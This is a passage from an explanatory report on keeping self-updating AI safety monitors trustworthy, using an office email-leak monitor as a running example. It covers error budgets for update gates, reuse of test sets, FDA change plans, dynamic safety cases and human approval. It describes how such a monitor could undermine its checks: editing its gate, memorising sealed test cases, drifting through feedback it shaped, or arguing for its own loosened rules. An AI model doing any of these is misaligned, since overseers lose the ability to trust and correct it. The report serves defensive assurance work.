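Here *x̄* is the measured average and *δₖ* is the error allowance for the *k*th test, meaning the highest permitted chance of accepting a harmful update. The chance of ever accepting a harmful update is at most the sum of all the allowances, called the error budget, whether or not the tests are independent. If the error budget is at most 5%, that chance stays within 5% even if the series never ends.

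One way to keep the sum within 5% is to halve the allowance with each test. The first test gets 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and the tenth about 0.005%. The first ten add up to 4.995%, so the company can still run more, but each test needs more evidence than the one before. The table gives the number of cases needed to confirm a measured improvement of five points with the bound above, and the number needed to show with the zero-failure formula that the office monitor leaks fewer than one confidential file in 1,000.

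| Test | Error allowance | Cases to confirm a five-point gain | Confidential emails, with none missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2,950 | 3,690 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 3,510 | 4,380 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 5,170 | 6,460 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 7,940 | 9,920 |

Every halving adds about 690 emails to the last column, so the 50th test would need 37,600. A series that shrinks more slowly needs fewer emails in the long run. With an allowance of *δ*/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which a later revision of *SGM* uses in its experiments, the 50th test needs 10,800.

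A test uses up part of the budget even if the update fails it, because each test gives a bad update a chance to pass. If the monitor drafts 30 versions of a rule and the gate runs a full test on each, the company has to count all 30 tests.

Such a budget eventually prevents any further updates if the company can collect only a limited number of cases for each test. With 10,000 emails per test, even a perfect score is enough only for the first ten tests under the halving series and the first 32 under the slower one. The revised *SGM* proves more generally that a system with a fixed total budget and a limit on the strength of evidence per test will almost surely accept only finitely many updates. The company could start a new budget each year, but the 5% would then apply to each year instead of the monitor's lifetime.

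Operators usually want to check results as they arrive, but repeated checking makes an ordinary test unreliable. *SGM* solves this with a bet. The gate starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes part of it on the new version doing better in each case. If the new version is no better, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/*δₖ* is at most *δₖ*. The gate can accept an update as soon as the money reaches that amount, which is 40 units for the first test in the table and 20,480 for the tenth. The 2025 formula carried the money over from one update to the next, so winnings from a good update could help a bad one get accepted. In the revision's simulations, the money starts at one unit for every update.

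### What the Statistical Gödel Machine has shown in practice

In the revision, Wu and colleagues also correct the certified gain of 5.51 percentage points they first reported on CIFAR-100, a set of labelled images. They report that this figure came from a different baseline and that the properly matched runs gave a gain of 1.54 points. They treat the early experiments as exploratory.

Their new simulations have 40 rounds each and 2,000 runs per setting. With the shared budget, the gate accepted at least one update that did not help in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs. When it tested every update at the 5% level, this happened in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs. The latter rate is far below the 92% in the office example, mainly because some candidates were real improvements, a quick screening removed most of the useless ones, and the main test made fewer errors than its 5% level allows.

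Nearly all the mistaken approvals that the budget prevented were of useless updates, not harmful ones. The budget also blocked good updates, and did so more often. When the larger improvements were worth only 0.10 on the simulation's scale, the gate accepted 0.32 good updates per run with the budget and 1.30 without it. A monitor with such a gate would rarely get worse, but it would also improve slowly.

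In the one complete training run, the gate accepted a version of an image classifier that was 11.9 points better than its predecessor. It then rejected a candidate that scored 0.4 points higher during development but performed no differently on 25,000 random test draws. The run shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but two decisions are too few to confirm its error rate over a long series of updates.

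### Why good monitors are harder to improve

An update usually improves some cases and damages others. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when the improvement is certain to outweigh the damage. Let *Z* be the share of cases that the current version gets wrong and *L* the improvement on those cases, measured as a share of all cases. Let *D* be the largest average change that the gate permits on the cases the current version gets right. The overall gain is then at least

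*L* − (1 − *Z*)*D*.

Suppose a monitor is wrong in 10% of cases and an update corrects half of them, so *L* is 5 points. If the gate permits an average change of 2 points in the cases the monitor already gets right, the damage is at most 1.8 points and the monitor gains at least 3.2. If the monitor is wrong in only 1% of cases, correcting half of them adds 0.5 points, but the possible damage is 1.98, so the gate has to reject the update even if it damages nothing.

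A company with a good monitor therefore needs a smaller *D*, and confirming that an update stays within that limit takes more cases. Cai and colleagues also offer a rule that measures the damage each candidate does instead of assuming the maximum. This rule allows further improvement, but testing can still require more cases as the remaining gains shrink. Neither *L* nor *D* distinguishes leaks from false alarms, so a monitor could pass with a few more leaks if it had many fewer false alarms. The company therefore has to apply the rule to harmful and harmless cases separately.

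### Testing on the same cases again

The original guarantee by Cai and colleagues requires fresh reference data after every accepted update. Many companies would prefer to reuse one good test set, but it becomes less informative each time the monitor learns from the results. Suppose 50 candidate policies each have a true accuracy of 90%, and the gate scores them on the same 400 cases. If their errors are independent, the best candidate will score about 93% by luck. A monitor that sees the scores will keep that candidate and build on it, and later candidates will inherit features that raise scores on those 400 cases without improving accuracy on others.

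An error budget does not correct for this, because each of its tests is valid only if the monitor chose the candidate without knowing how it would do on the test cases. Feng and colleagues meet this condition by testing each candidate only on cases that the manufacturer collects after the monitor has chosen it.

Machine-learning competitions face the same problem, since contestants submit many entries that are scored on the same hidden test set. With the Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015, the organisers announce a new score only if it clearly beats the contestant's previous best. The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published the same year, adds random noise to the results and uses the hidden cases only to flag clear differences from the training results. Both methods reveal less about the test set, so it can be reused more times.

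A self-changing monitor needs access to its failures to learn from them, so the company should keep two collections of cases. The monitor can have full access to one. The other should stay in the fixed core, where the gate uses it to test updates and reports only whether each one passed. Feng and colleagues point out that even a well-protected collection cannot test an update that uses information nobody recorded. For example, if the stored emails do not include the recipient's group, the gate cannot use them to test a rule about auditors.

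Wu and colleagues instead keep a pool of 49,968 images and draw a new random sample from it for each test, after fixing the candidate. They prove that the test stays valid even if earlier results influenced the candidate, but this guarantee applies only to the pool. A monitor that had gradually memorised the pool would pass the test and still fail on new email.

### Plans that a regulator approves in advance

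Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, and the August 2025 version recommends the same three.

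| Part of the plan | What it contains | A version for the office monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, its purpose and how often it will happen | The monitor may add or narrow rules about finance files |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining, tests, pass marks and installation | Each rule must pass a leak test and a false-alarm test on sealed cases |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks | A new rule may block the auditors, so the tests include their emails |

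The guidance is not binding, but selling a device that departs from its approved plan is generally illegal. If an update fails its preset criteria or falls outside the plan, the manufacturer will probably need a new application before installing it. Changing the plan also generally requires a new application, so the plan has the same role as a monitor's fixed core.

US law also contains a partial safeguard against creep. Manufacturers can bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before the plan's changes. An updated version can serve as the standard for other devices only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

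The plans fit self-changing monitors imperfectly. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Nobody could have listed the finance-folder rule before the price list leaked, so a monitor's plan would have to describe kinds of rule and the tests those rules must pass. The FDA is willing to consider updates that software installs by itself, but it regards them as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for them.

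The FDA also recommends linking every planned change to a particular test. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) describes how treating an update as a single unit hides which of its lasting changes affect safety, and linking each change to a test would help with this. If one update adds a rule and rewrites a stored precedent, the gate should examine both.

Experience with the plans is still limited. According to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, a study covering 2023 to 2025 found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices were not using the plans.

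The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A substantial modification to such a system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs of such a system influence its later inputs, which could happen to a monitor that retrains on its own past decisions. Neither article limits the errors that accumulate over many updates.

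The 2024 text applied these rules to the Act's listed high-risk uses from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest, so providers need to check which date applies to them. The office monitor would probably not count as high-risk, but a monitor used as a safety component in an electricity network probably would.

### Finding enough cases

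An error budget is calculated the same way whether an update changes a rule, a prompt or a model's weights. The difficulty is getting enough test data. In the halving example, the ten leak tests together need about 68,000 fresh emails with confidential files. Collecting them at ten a month would take more than 560 years, so almost all would have to be artificial.

Comparing two policies takes less work than measuring a leak rate, because cases that both policies decide the same way do not affect the comparison. In the second test of the image classifier, only 806 of the 25,000 draws counted, since on the rest both versions were right or both were wrong. In a shadow run, reviewers would therefore need to label only the emails on which the old and new policies disagree. But they would never see a leak that both policies missed, so this method cannot show that the leak rate is below one in 1,000.

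Testing on more cases does not correct for biased labels. Suppose the judge's errors make every new policy look two points better than it is. An update that worsens the monitor by one point will then appear to improve it by one point, and a larger test will make the gate more likely to accept it.

The test cases also have to resemble the ones that arrive after the update, but attackers change their methods once a policy starts to block them. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, adds a correction for such effects to the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate. The proof does not apply when a system's updates change its own data, and Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantee still holds in that case. Sengupta also left this gate out of the main coding experiments because it took too long to run.

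An error budget limits the chance of accepting a harmful update, but not the damage such an update can do. For example, if a supplier has already read a price list, restoring the old policy will not undo the disclosure. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends separate authorisation, and physical or spending limits, for actions with serious consequences.

The company can save much of its budget by separating updates that tighten the policy from those that loosen it. An update that provably only tightens the policy permits no new leaks, so it needs no new leak test. It still needs a false-alarm test, but harmless emails are plentiful. Even at the tenth allowance in the halving series, about 990 of them are enough to show a false-alarm rate below 1% if the monitor blocks none, though more are needed if it blocks some. If eight of the ten updates only tighten the policy, the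 two that loosen it can use the first two allowances in a separate leak budget. Their leak tests then need 3,690 and 4,380 confidential emails instead of up to 9,920.

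## Combining the evidence in an assurance case

An error budget limits how often the gate accepts a harmful update by chance. It gives no protection if an update has edited the gate, if the test cases carry wrong labels, or if operators cannot switch off a bad policy. To claim that its monitor is safe enough, the company needs evidence on all of these points, an argument that the evidence is sufficient, and a way to notice when part of it no longer holds. Engineers of aircraft and self-driving cars have worked on such arguments for about a decade, mostly under the name of dynamic safety cases. (A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety.)

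### Linking claims to live data

Engineers traditionally wrote a safety case to get a system approved and seldom changed it afterwards. In 2015, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed keeping the safety case up to date throughout a system's life, in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. Denney and Pai's *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes this as the first proposal to connect safety monitoring to changes in the safety argument.

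UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, has engineers attach safety performance indicators to claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and if the measurement crosses the threshold, the engineers treat the claim as violated. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as accidents. Leading indicators count warning signs, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. For the office monitor, a lagging indicator would be the number of confirmed leaks, and a leading indicator would be the number of fake confidential files that the company plants and the monitor misses.

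Denney and Pai use the example of an aircraft that steers itself along a runway to show why leading indicators matter. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and one safeguard switches the network off when it goes wrong. In their illustrative numbers, this safeguard failed in 8 of 32 flight tests. After release, the operators let the network run longer before switching it off so that aircraft clear the runway faster, and the safeguard's failure rate rises to 40%. The estimated probability that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway rises by about half but stays in the same risk category. When the operators also delay the emergency brake, the estimate rises to 15 times its original value and exceeds the safety target, although no aircraft has left the runway.

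The calculation works only because it still counts failures against the original requirement. Denney and Pai insist that the measurement stay the same when operators relax a safeguard. Otherwise the four failures would no longer count, and the estimate would not rise. A monitor that writes its own rules could make this mistake by measuring leaks against its latest rule.

Engineers must also decide when a measurement should trigger a review. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) give a rule for this in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*. If an event should occur with a probability of at most *p* per use, engineers expect at most *kp* events in the next *k* uses. They recalculate the risk if the count exceeds *kp*, rounded to the nearest whole number, and stop the system if the new risk is above the target.

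Suppose the office sends 120 emails with confidential files in a year, and at most one in 1,000 may get through. Then *kp* is 0.12, which rounds to zero, so a single leak triggers a review. A monitor exactly at the limit would have an 11% chance of at least one leak in a year, so one leak does not prove that the monitor has exceeded it. A year without leaks proves even less, because it is consistent with a miss rate of up to 2.5%, or 25 times the limit. Ordinary traffic contains too few confidential files to support the claim, so the planted files are essential.

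### From aircraft to AI models

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to the most capable AI models. They proposed software that helps developers revise a safety case, partly automatically, when a model or its surroundings change, and they adopted UL 4600's indicators for it.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most other work on safety cases for such models still concentrates on the decision to release them. They object that this work treats a model as safe because its developers found no dangerous behaviour in tests. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, of which testing was only one part.

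According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), assurance cases usually assume a fairly stable system, a fairly stable body of evidence, and people who manage the changes. A self-changing monitor can violate all three assumptions. It rewrites its policy, its decisions affect which failures it learns from, and it may produce updates faster than people can revise the argument by hand.

### A robot that adapts to satisfy its case

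In ENTRUST, the controller chose a configuration and then filled the gaps in the argument. *AC-ROS* (Cheng, Clark and colleagues, 2020) also uses the argument to guide adaptation. It extends the Robot Operating System, which many research and industrial robots use but which does not itself ensure that a robot still meets its requirements after adapting. Engineers draw the assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation, and AC-ROS builds a MAPE-K loop from the diagram. While the robot runs, the loop uses the diagram to manage the robot's adaptations and keep its behaviour within the requirements.

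The team implemented AC-ROS and tested it on EvoRally, a one-fifth-scale self-driving vehicle. The test supports the claim that an assurance case can be a working part of a control loop. But it provides little evidence about how often the method would prevent accidents, and none about a monitor that has to judge the meaning of text.

*MoDALAS*, a later system from the same group, is closer to the monitor's problem. It checks a model of the system's goals at runtime to decide whether to trust the learned components in the current conditions, and aims to use them only in conditions comparable to those the engineers tested. An office monitor could apply its self-written rules only to the kinds of email its tests covered and send the rest to the fallback.

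A monitor that adapts to satisfy its assurance case must not be able to edit that case. The claims, the thresholds and the list of required evidence therefore belong in the fixed core, and the monitor can only trigger the tests that renew the evidence.

### A case for the office monitor

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that a top claim identify the system and model versions, the tasks and tools, the operating conditions, who has authority over what, and the acceptable risk. For the office, it could read: "When the office agent, running on its current model, sends email through the company's mail server, the monitor lets through at most one confidential file in 1,000." A separate claim limits false alarms to 1%.

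Five sub-claims support the limit on leaks. The last column of the table lists possible defeaters, which are facts that would undermine a claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Who or what renews it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No update can change the fixed core | The monitor's account cannot write to the gate, log, fallback, sealed test cases or assurance case | A separate program before each update; an engineer after each server change | A test write succeeds, or a core file differs from the approved copy |
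| 2. Every update in force passed the gate | A proof that it only tightens the policy, or a leak test on sealed cases; a false-alarm test either way | The gate, for each update | The policy in use has no matching test record, or the monitor has seen the sealed cases |
| 3. The series stays within its limits | Comparisons with every approved version, and the error budget spent so far | The gate, for each update; an outside reviewer each year | A test is missing from the count, or the total damage exceeds the limit |
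| 4. The feedback is sound | A second person's labels for a random sample of reports and allowed emails; planted files | Staff, each month | The two sets of labels often disagree, or a planted file gets out and the records do not show it |
| 5. Suspension and rollback work | A drill in which operators switch to the fallback, restore an old version and replay old emails | Operators, each quarter and whenever the monitor starts storing a new kind of data | The restored version decides the old emails differently, or mail leaves during the switch |

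The argument works like a proof by induction. The first policy met the limit when the company released the monitor, and sub-claims 2 and 3 extend that result from each policy to the next. Sub-claim 1 is that the same gate tested every update, and sub-claim 4 is that the gate's labels were correct. If sub-claim 5 holds, a bad policy stays in use for less time, although leaks are no less likely.

The rows are not independent. If staff wrongly believe that suppliers may see planned prices, they will mislabel both the reports and the sealed cases, which undermines sub-claims 2, 3 and 4. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes. The company should therefore have people who do not handle the monitor's feedback label the sealed cases, using the written sharing rules.

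Operators also need to see at a glance whether the main claim still has support. Denney and colleagues colour each claim green, orange or red according to its live data and pass the colours up the diagram. Under their strict rule, one red sub-claim turns the main claim red, while their permissive rule allows this only if no other sub-claim is green. The office case needs the strict rule because, if an update has rewritten the gate, four green sub-claims do not show that the main claim holds, especially as the rewritten gate supplied the evidence for two of them.

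### One update, from draft to rollback

Suppose the finance-folder rule blocks the accounts from going to the auditors. On Monday, the monitor drafts an exception that allows any finance file to go to the auditors' firm.

The exception permits emails that the current policy refuses, so proofs about tightening the policy don't cover it. There is no evidence for sub-claims 2 and 3 under the new policy, but both still hold for the old one, so the old policy stays in force. Until the tests are complete, the monitor may use the old policy to decide on emails and may propose other changes to that policy. The monitor may not install the exception, build further updates on it, or use it to label past emails. A person reads and releases the accounts that are waiting for the auditors.

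By Wednesday, the gate has tested the new policy on 3,690 sealed emails with confidential files, and the policy has missed none of them. It has also passed the false-alarm test. The exception loosens the policy, so it needs a manager's approval, which a manager gives. Sub-claims 2 and 3 now hold for the new policy, and the monitor installs it.

On Friday, the agent attaches the planned price cuts to an email for the auditors. The list is in the finance folder, so the exception lets it through, although the auditors are not allowed to see future prices. An employee reports the leak. The gate missed the problem because none of the sealed emails contained a price list addressed to an auditor.

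All five sub-claims are still marked green. The update passed its gate, the core is intact, and the employee's report was correct. But the assumption that the sealed emails resemble real ones has failed. Ratiu and colleagues recommend watching for cases like this, where harm occurs without any lower-level indicator giving a warning. Such a case shows that the set of indicators has a gap, so correcting the rule alone is not enough.

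This determines how much the company has to suspend. Ratiu and colleagues describe responses for vehicles that range from lowering speeds to grounding the whole fleet. The office's fallback should hold all mail allowed by any update that loosened the policy, not just emails to the auditors, because all of those updates relied on the same sealed emails to pass and are now in doubt. Updates that provably tightened the policy can stay, because their proofs did not use the sealed emails.

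Rolling back to Monday's policy stops the agent from sending the list again, but it cannot retrieve the copy on the auditors' mail server, and anyone who has read the list still knows what it says. The company has to ask the auditors to delete the file, and it may also have to change its prices. The leak stays in the record for the top claim because a rollback doesn't change the number of files leaked.

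Restoring the rule also does not remove everything that the exception influenced. Between Wednesday and Friday, the monitor may have stored emails to the auditors as examples of harmless sharing, and a later update may have learned from them. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey based on 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that one successful path is enough to prove that an attack works, whereas proof of recovery has to cover every place where the unsafe influence could act again. They found little evidence on how to repair what later updates have inherited, or on whether a repair lasts once the system starts changing again.

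To allow such a search, the log should record which policy was in force when the monitor stored each precedent and which precedents contributed to each update. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) proposes using such records to discard outdated memories, quarantine contaminated evidence and replay work from a safe point. The company can then restore the top claim by adding new price-list emails to the sealed set, retesting the suspended updates, and counting those tests against the error budget.

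Claims can also lapse without any update to the monitor. If the agent's provider replaces its language model, the leak tests no longer describe the emails the agent writes, although the evidence about file permissions still applies. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) is stricter and does not carry evidence over from one deployment to another. A lapsed claim is unsupported but may still be true. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a change in incoming data that invalidates the measurements behind a safety threshold, even though the system may still be operating safely.

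### When the monitor writes its own argument

A language model that can draft the auditors' exception can also draft an argument for it, such as "auditors have a duty of confidentiality, so finance files sent to them cannot leak". This argument sounds reasonable but, like the rule, does not account for the price list. If the same model then judges the argument, it will probably miss the price list again.

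People can write most of the assurance argument without an AI model. If they do this before release and the gate fills in the results, as in ENTRUST, the monitor contributes only the proposed rule and no text arguing for it. No program can settle the remaining questions, such as whether the sealed emails resemble real ones.

For those questions, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that people from outside the developer look for defeaters, with the explicit goal of finding flaws. It also proposes using several language models as an expert panel to estimate how likely each defeater is. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models that share a blind spot can all give the same wrong answer. The panel is more useful for suggesting doubts than for dismissing them, because people can check its suggestions and drop the far-fetched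 ones, but nobody checks a doubt it never raised.

A monitored model may also influence the evidence about its monitor, so each claim needs some evidence from sources the model cannot affect.

Some critics doubt that written cases are worth the effort. Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Safety engineers have a similar worry about "paper safety", in which the case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a case done properly organises the collection of evidence from the start of development. For a self-changing monitor, the case may be a formality if no result has ever delayed or stopped an update.

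### Updates that shape later updates

Chen and colleagues object that an update can pass its own test and still make the next test less reliable, even if every argument is made honestly. This can happen because guardrails, rollbacks and policy changes affect which updates a system will consider next, and on what evidence.

The finance-folder rule shows how this could happen. Once the rule blocks finance files, none can leak, so the only new feedback about them is complaints from staff whose emails the monitor blocked. These complaints favour an exception. After the monitor adds one, it stores the emails it allows as harmless precedents, which favour a wider exception. Each step is a correct response to the available feedback, but the previous step determined what feedback was available.

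Chen and colleagues describe a related way that a system might drift. If it keeps choosing updates because they worked locally, it may retain some whose safety depended on conditions that no longer hold. They present this as a possible mechanism and do not claim that usefulness and safety are always opposed. They also note that passing a check shows only that an update complies with the controls in that check, and those controls may not cover everything users need.

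The office can limit this effect with evidence that does not depend on the current policy. People should label a random sample of all the emails the agent tries to send, including those the monitor refuses, and the company should plant files of kinds that the monitor now always blocks. The gate also has to retest old threats after later updates, as Sangfor's does, because a test run right after a repair cannot show whether the fault returns.

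### Whether to put a number on confidence

Managers would like to know how confident they can be in the top claim. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate this for a small part of a published safety case, which argues that an AI model cannot help attackers break into computer systems. The fragment had seven parts, and all of them had to be true. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each part needed about 99.3% confidence, since 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. They considered such confidence very hard to justify for judgements about the future, and expected a complete case to be harder still. They added that if several different arguments supported the same claim, each might need less confidence.

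The office case has five sub-claims. With 95% confidence in each, confidence that all five are true is at least 75%, because the five doubts of 5% add up to 25%. This limit holds however the errors are related. Multiplying the five confidences gives 77%, but that requires independent errors, and these are not independent. Neither figure includes the doubt about whether the sealed emails resemble real ones, the assumption that failed on Friday.

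Supporters of numbers reply that a simple alarm hides useful information. *CUBICS* (2026) criticises runtime monitors that report only whether a system has violated a constraint, without estimating how likely a failure is. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) offer a method in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. They divide the opinion on a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* observations that meet the threshold and *s* that violate it,

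belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

Ten good observations give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. The method combines each new group of observations with the earlier opinion, then applies an extra penalty if there were violations, so confidence grows slowly but drops at once when violations occur. In a simulated car that had to detect traffic cones, belief fell when the detector missed at least half the cones in view and recovered gradually afterwards.

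This behaviour suits an alarm, but Herd and colleagues make clear that the extra penalty means the result is no longer the probability that the claim is true. Their simulation also provided the position of every cone, whereas in the office somebody has to find out which emails contained confidential files. They suggest acting only when a drop lasts for a set period, so that the system doesn't keep switching back and forth. That makes sense for a detector that sometimes misses a few cones, but a company should respond to a confirmed leak immediately.

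Anyone with the data can check a test result such as "the leak rate is below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence", and the gate can rely on it. A statement such as "we are 75% confident in the whole case" instead summarises people's opinions about the argument. Such estimates may help reviewers find the weakest part of the case, and Barrett and colleagues found that making them can improve a case even though the numbers are hard to defend. The gate should not use them to decide whether an update goes live.

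### Which updates a person should approve

People disagree most about how much of this process needs human approval. Some think a person should approve every update, which has been the traditional assumption in assurance cases. Carwehl and colleagues likewise leave the choice of a new requirement to a person, who may notice when a formal rule does not match what people meant by it.

A second group would require approval only for changes that extend what a system may do. Under the FDA's change plans, for example, a manufacturer needs new approval only for changes outside the plan. For a monitor, a similar rule would require approval for updates that loosen the policy or change the requirement it has to meet. Updates that provably tighten the policy could go live automatically.

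Sangfor has people confirm only the trigger, to make it harder for attackers to poison the training data. It relies mainly on tests to catch faults in the later steps.

The remaining option, which closes a leak fastest, is to review updates after they take effect, as in Slater's monitor, where operators can switch off an active rule. Herd and colleagues likewise expect regulators and auditors to prefer periodic summaries to a live stream of data, but they do not suggest that these summaries replace checks before an update.

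The workload differs greatly between Slater's monitor and Sangfor's staff. Slater's monitor wrote about 240 rules in response to 520 attacks. Approving them all at ten minutes per rule would take 40 hours, while the attacks continued. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours per threat, or 30 hours for the 15 threats they found in two months.

Whether approval is worth the time depends on what reviewers can detect. They can find faults in written rules and code. Human reviewers found security weaknesses that the language model's audit in EVOLVE had missed. A human audit also found that the judge prompt in Wahi's system had no scoring rubric.

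Reviewers are less likely to notice how an update affects cases they are not thinking about. Someone who read only the proposed rule and the failure it fixed would probably have approved many of the updates that Tayebati and colleagues' gate rejected for making another case worse. The manager who approved the auditors' exception had the same difficulty, because the rule looked sensible and the screen showed nothing about price lists. Reviewers therefore need to see the emails on which the old and new policies disagree.

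People tend to trust a system that is usually right. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on people who supervise automated systems. They found that people with several tasks often overlook the automation's errors, that this affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not prevent it. A manager who approves 50 updates a year, each marked "passed" by the gate, is in a similar position.

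The company can measure how often reviewers miss faulty updates by adding updates with known faults to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they reject all 20, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, but the company at least has an estimate. Without such a test, the assurance case rests on an unsupported assumption that human approval catches faulty updates.

For a monitor with written rules, the second position makes the best use of people's time. Most fixes for leaks tighten the policy, and a program can install them within minutes after checking that they do not cause too many false alarms or block any message that must always go through. People then have time to examine the few updates that loosen the policy. It is better to review these before installation, because an email wrongly allowed will already have been sent by the time of a later review, while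 a mistaken tightening update only delays some mail.

For a monitor that retrains its weights, the second position becomes the same as the first. No solver can show that a retrained classifier only tightens the policy, so every update might loosen it and would need approval. Reviewers cannot read the weights either, so they have to judge the test results, a sample of the changed decisions and the quality of the labels. Review need not slow updates much. Sangfor's updates take at least 16 hours each, so an hour of review would add about 6%.
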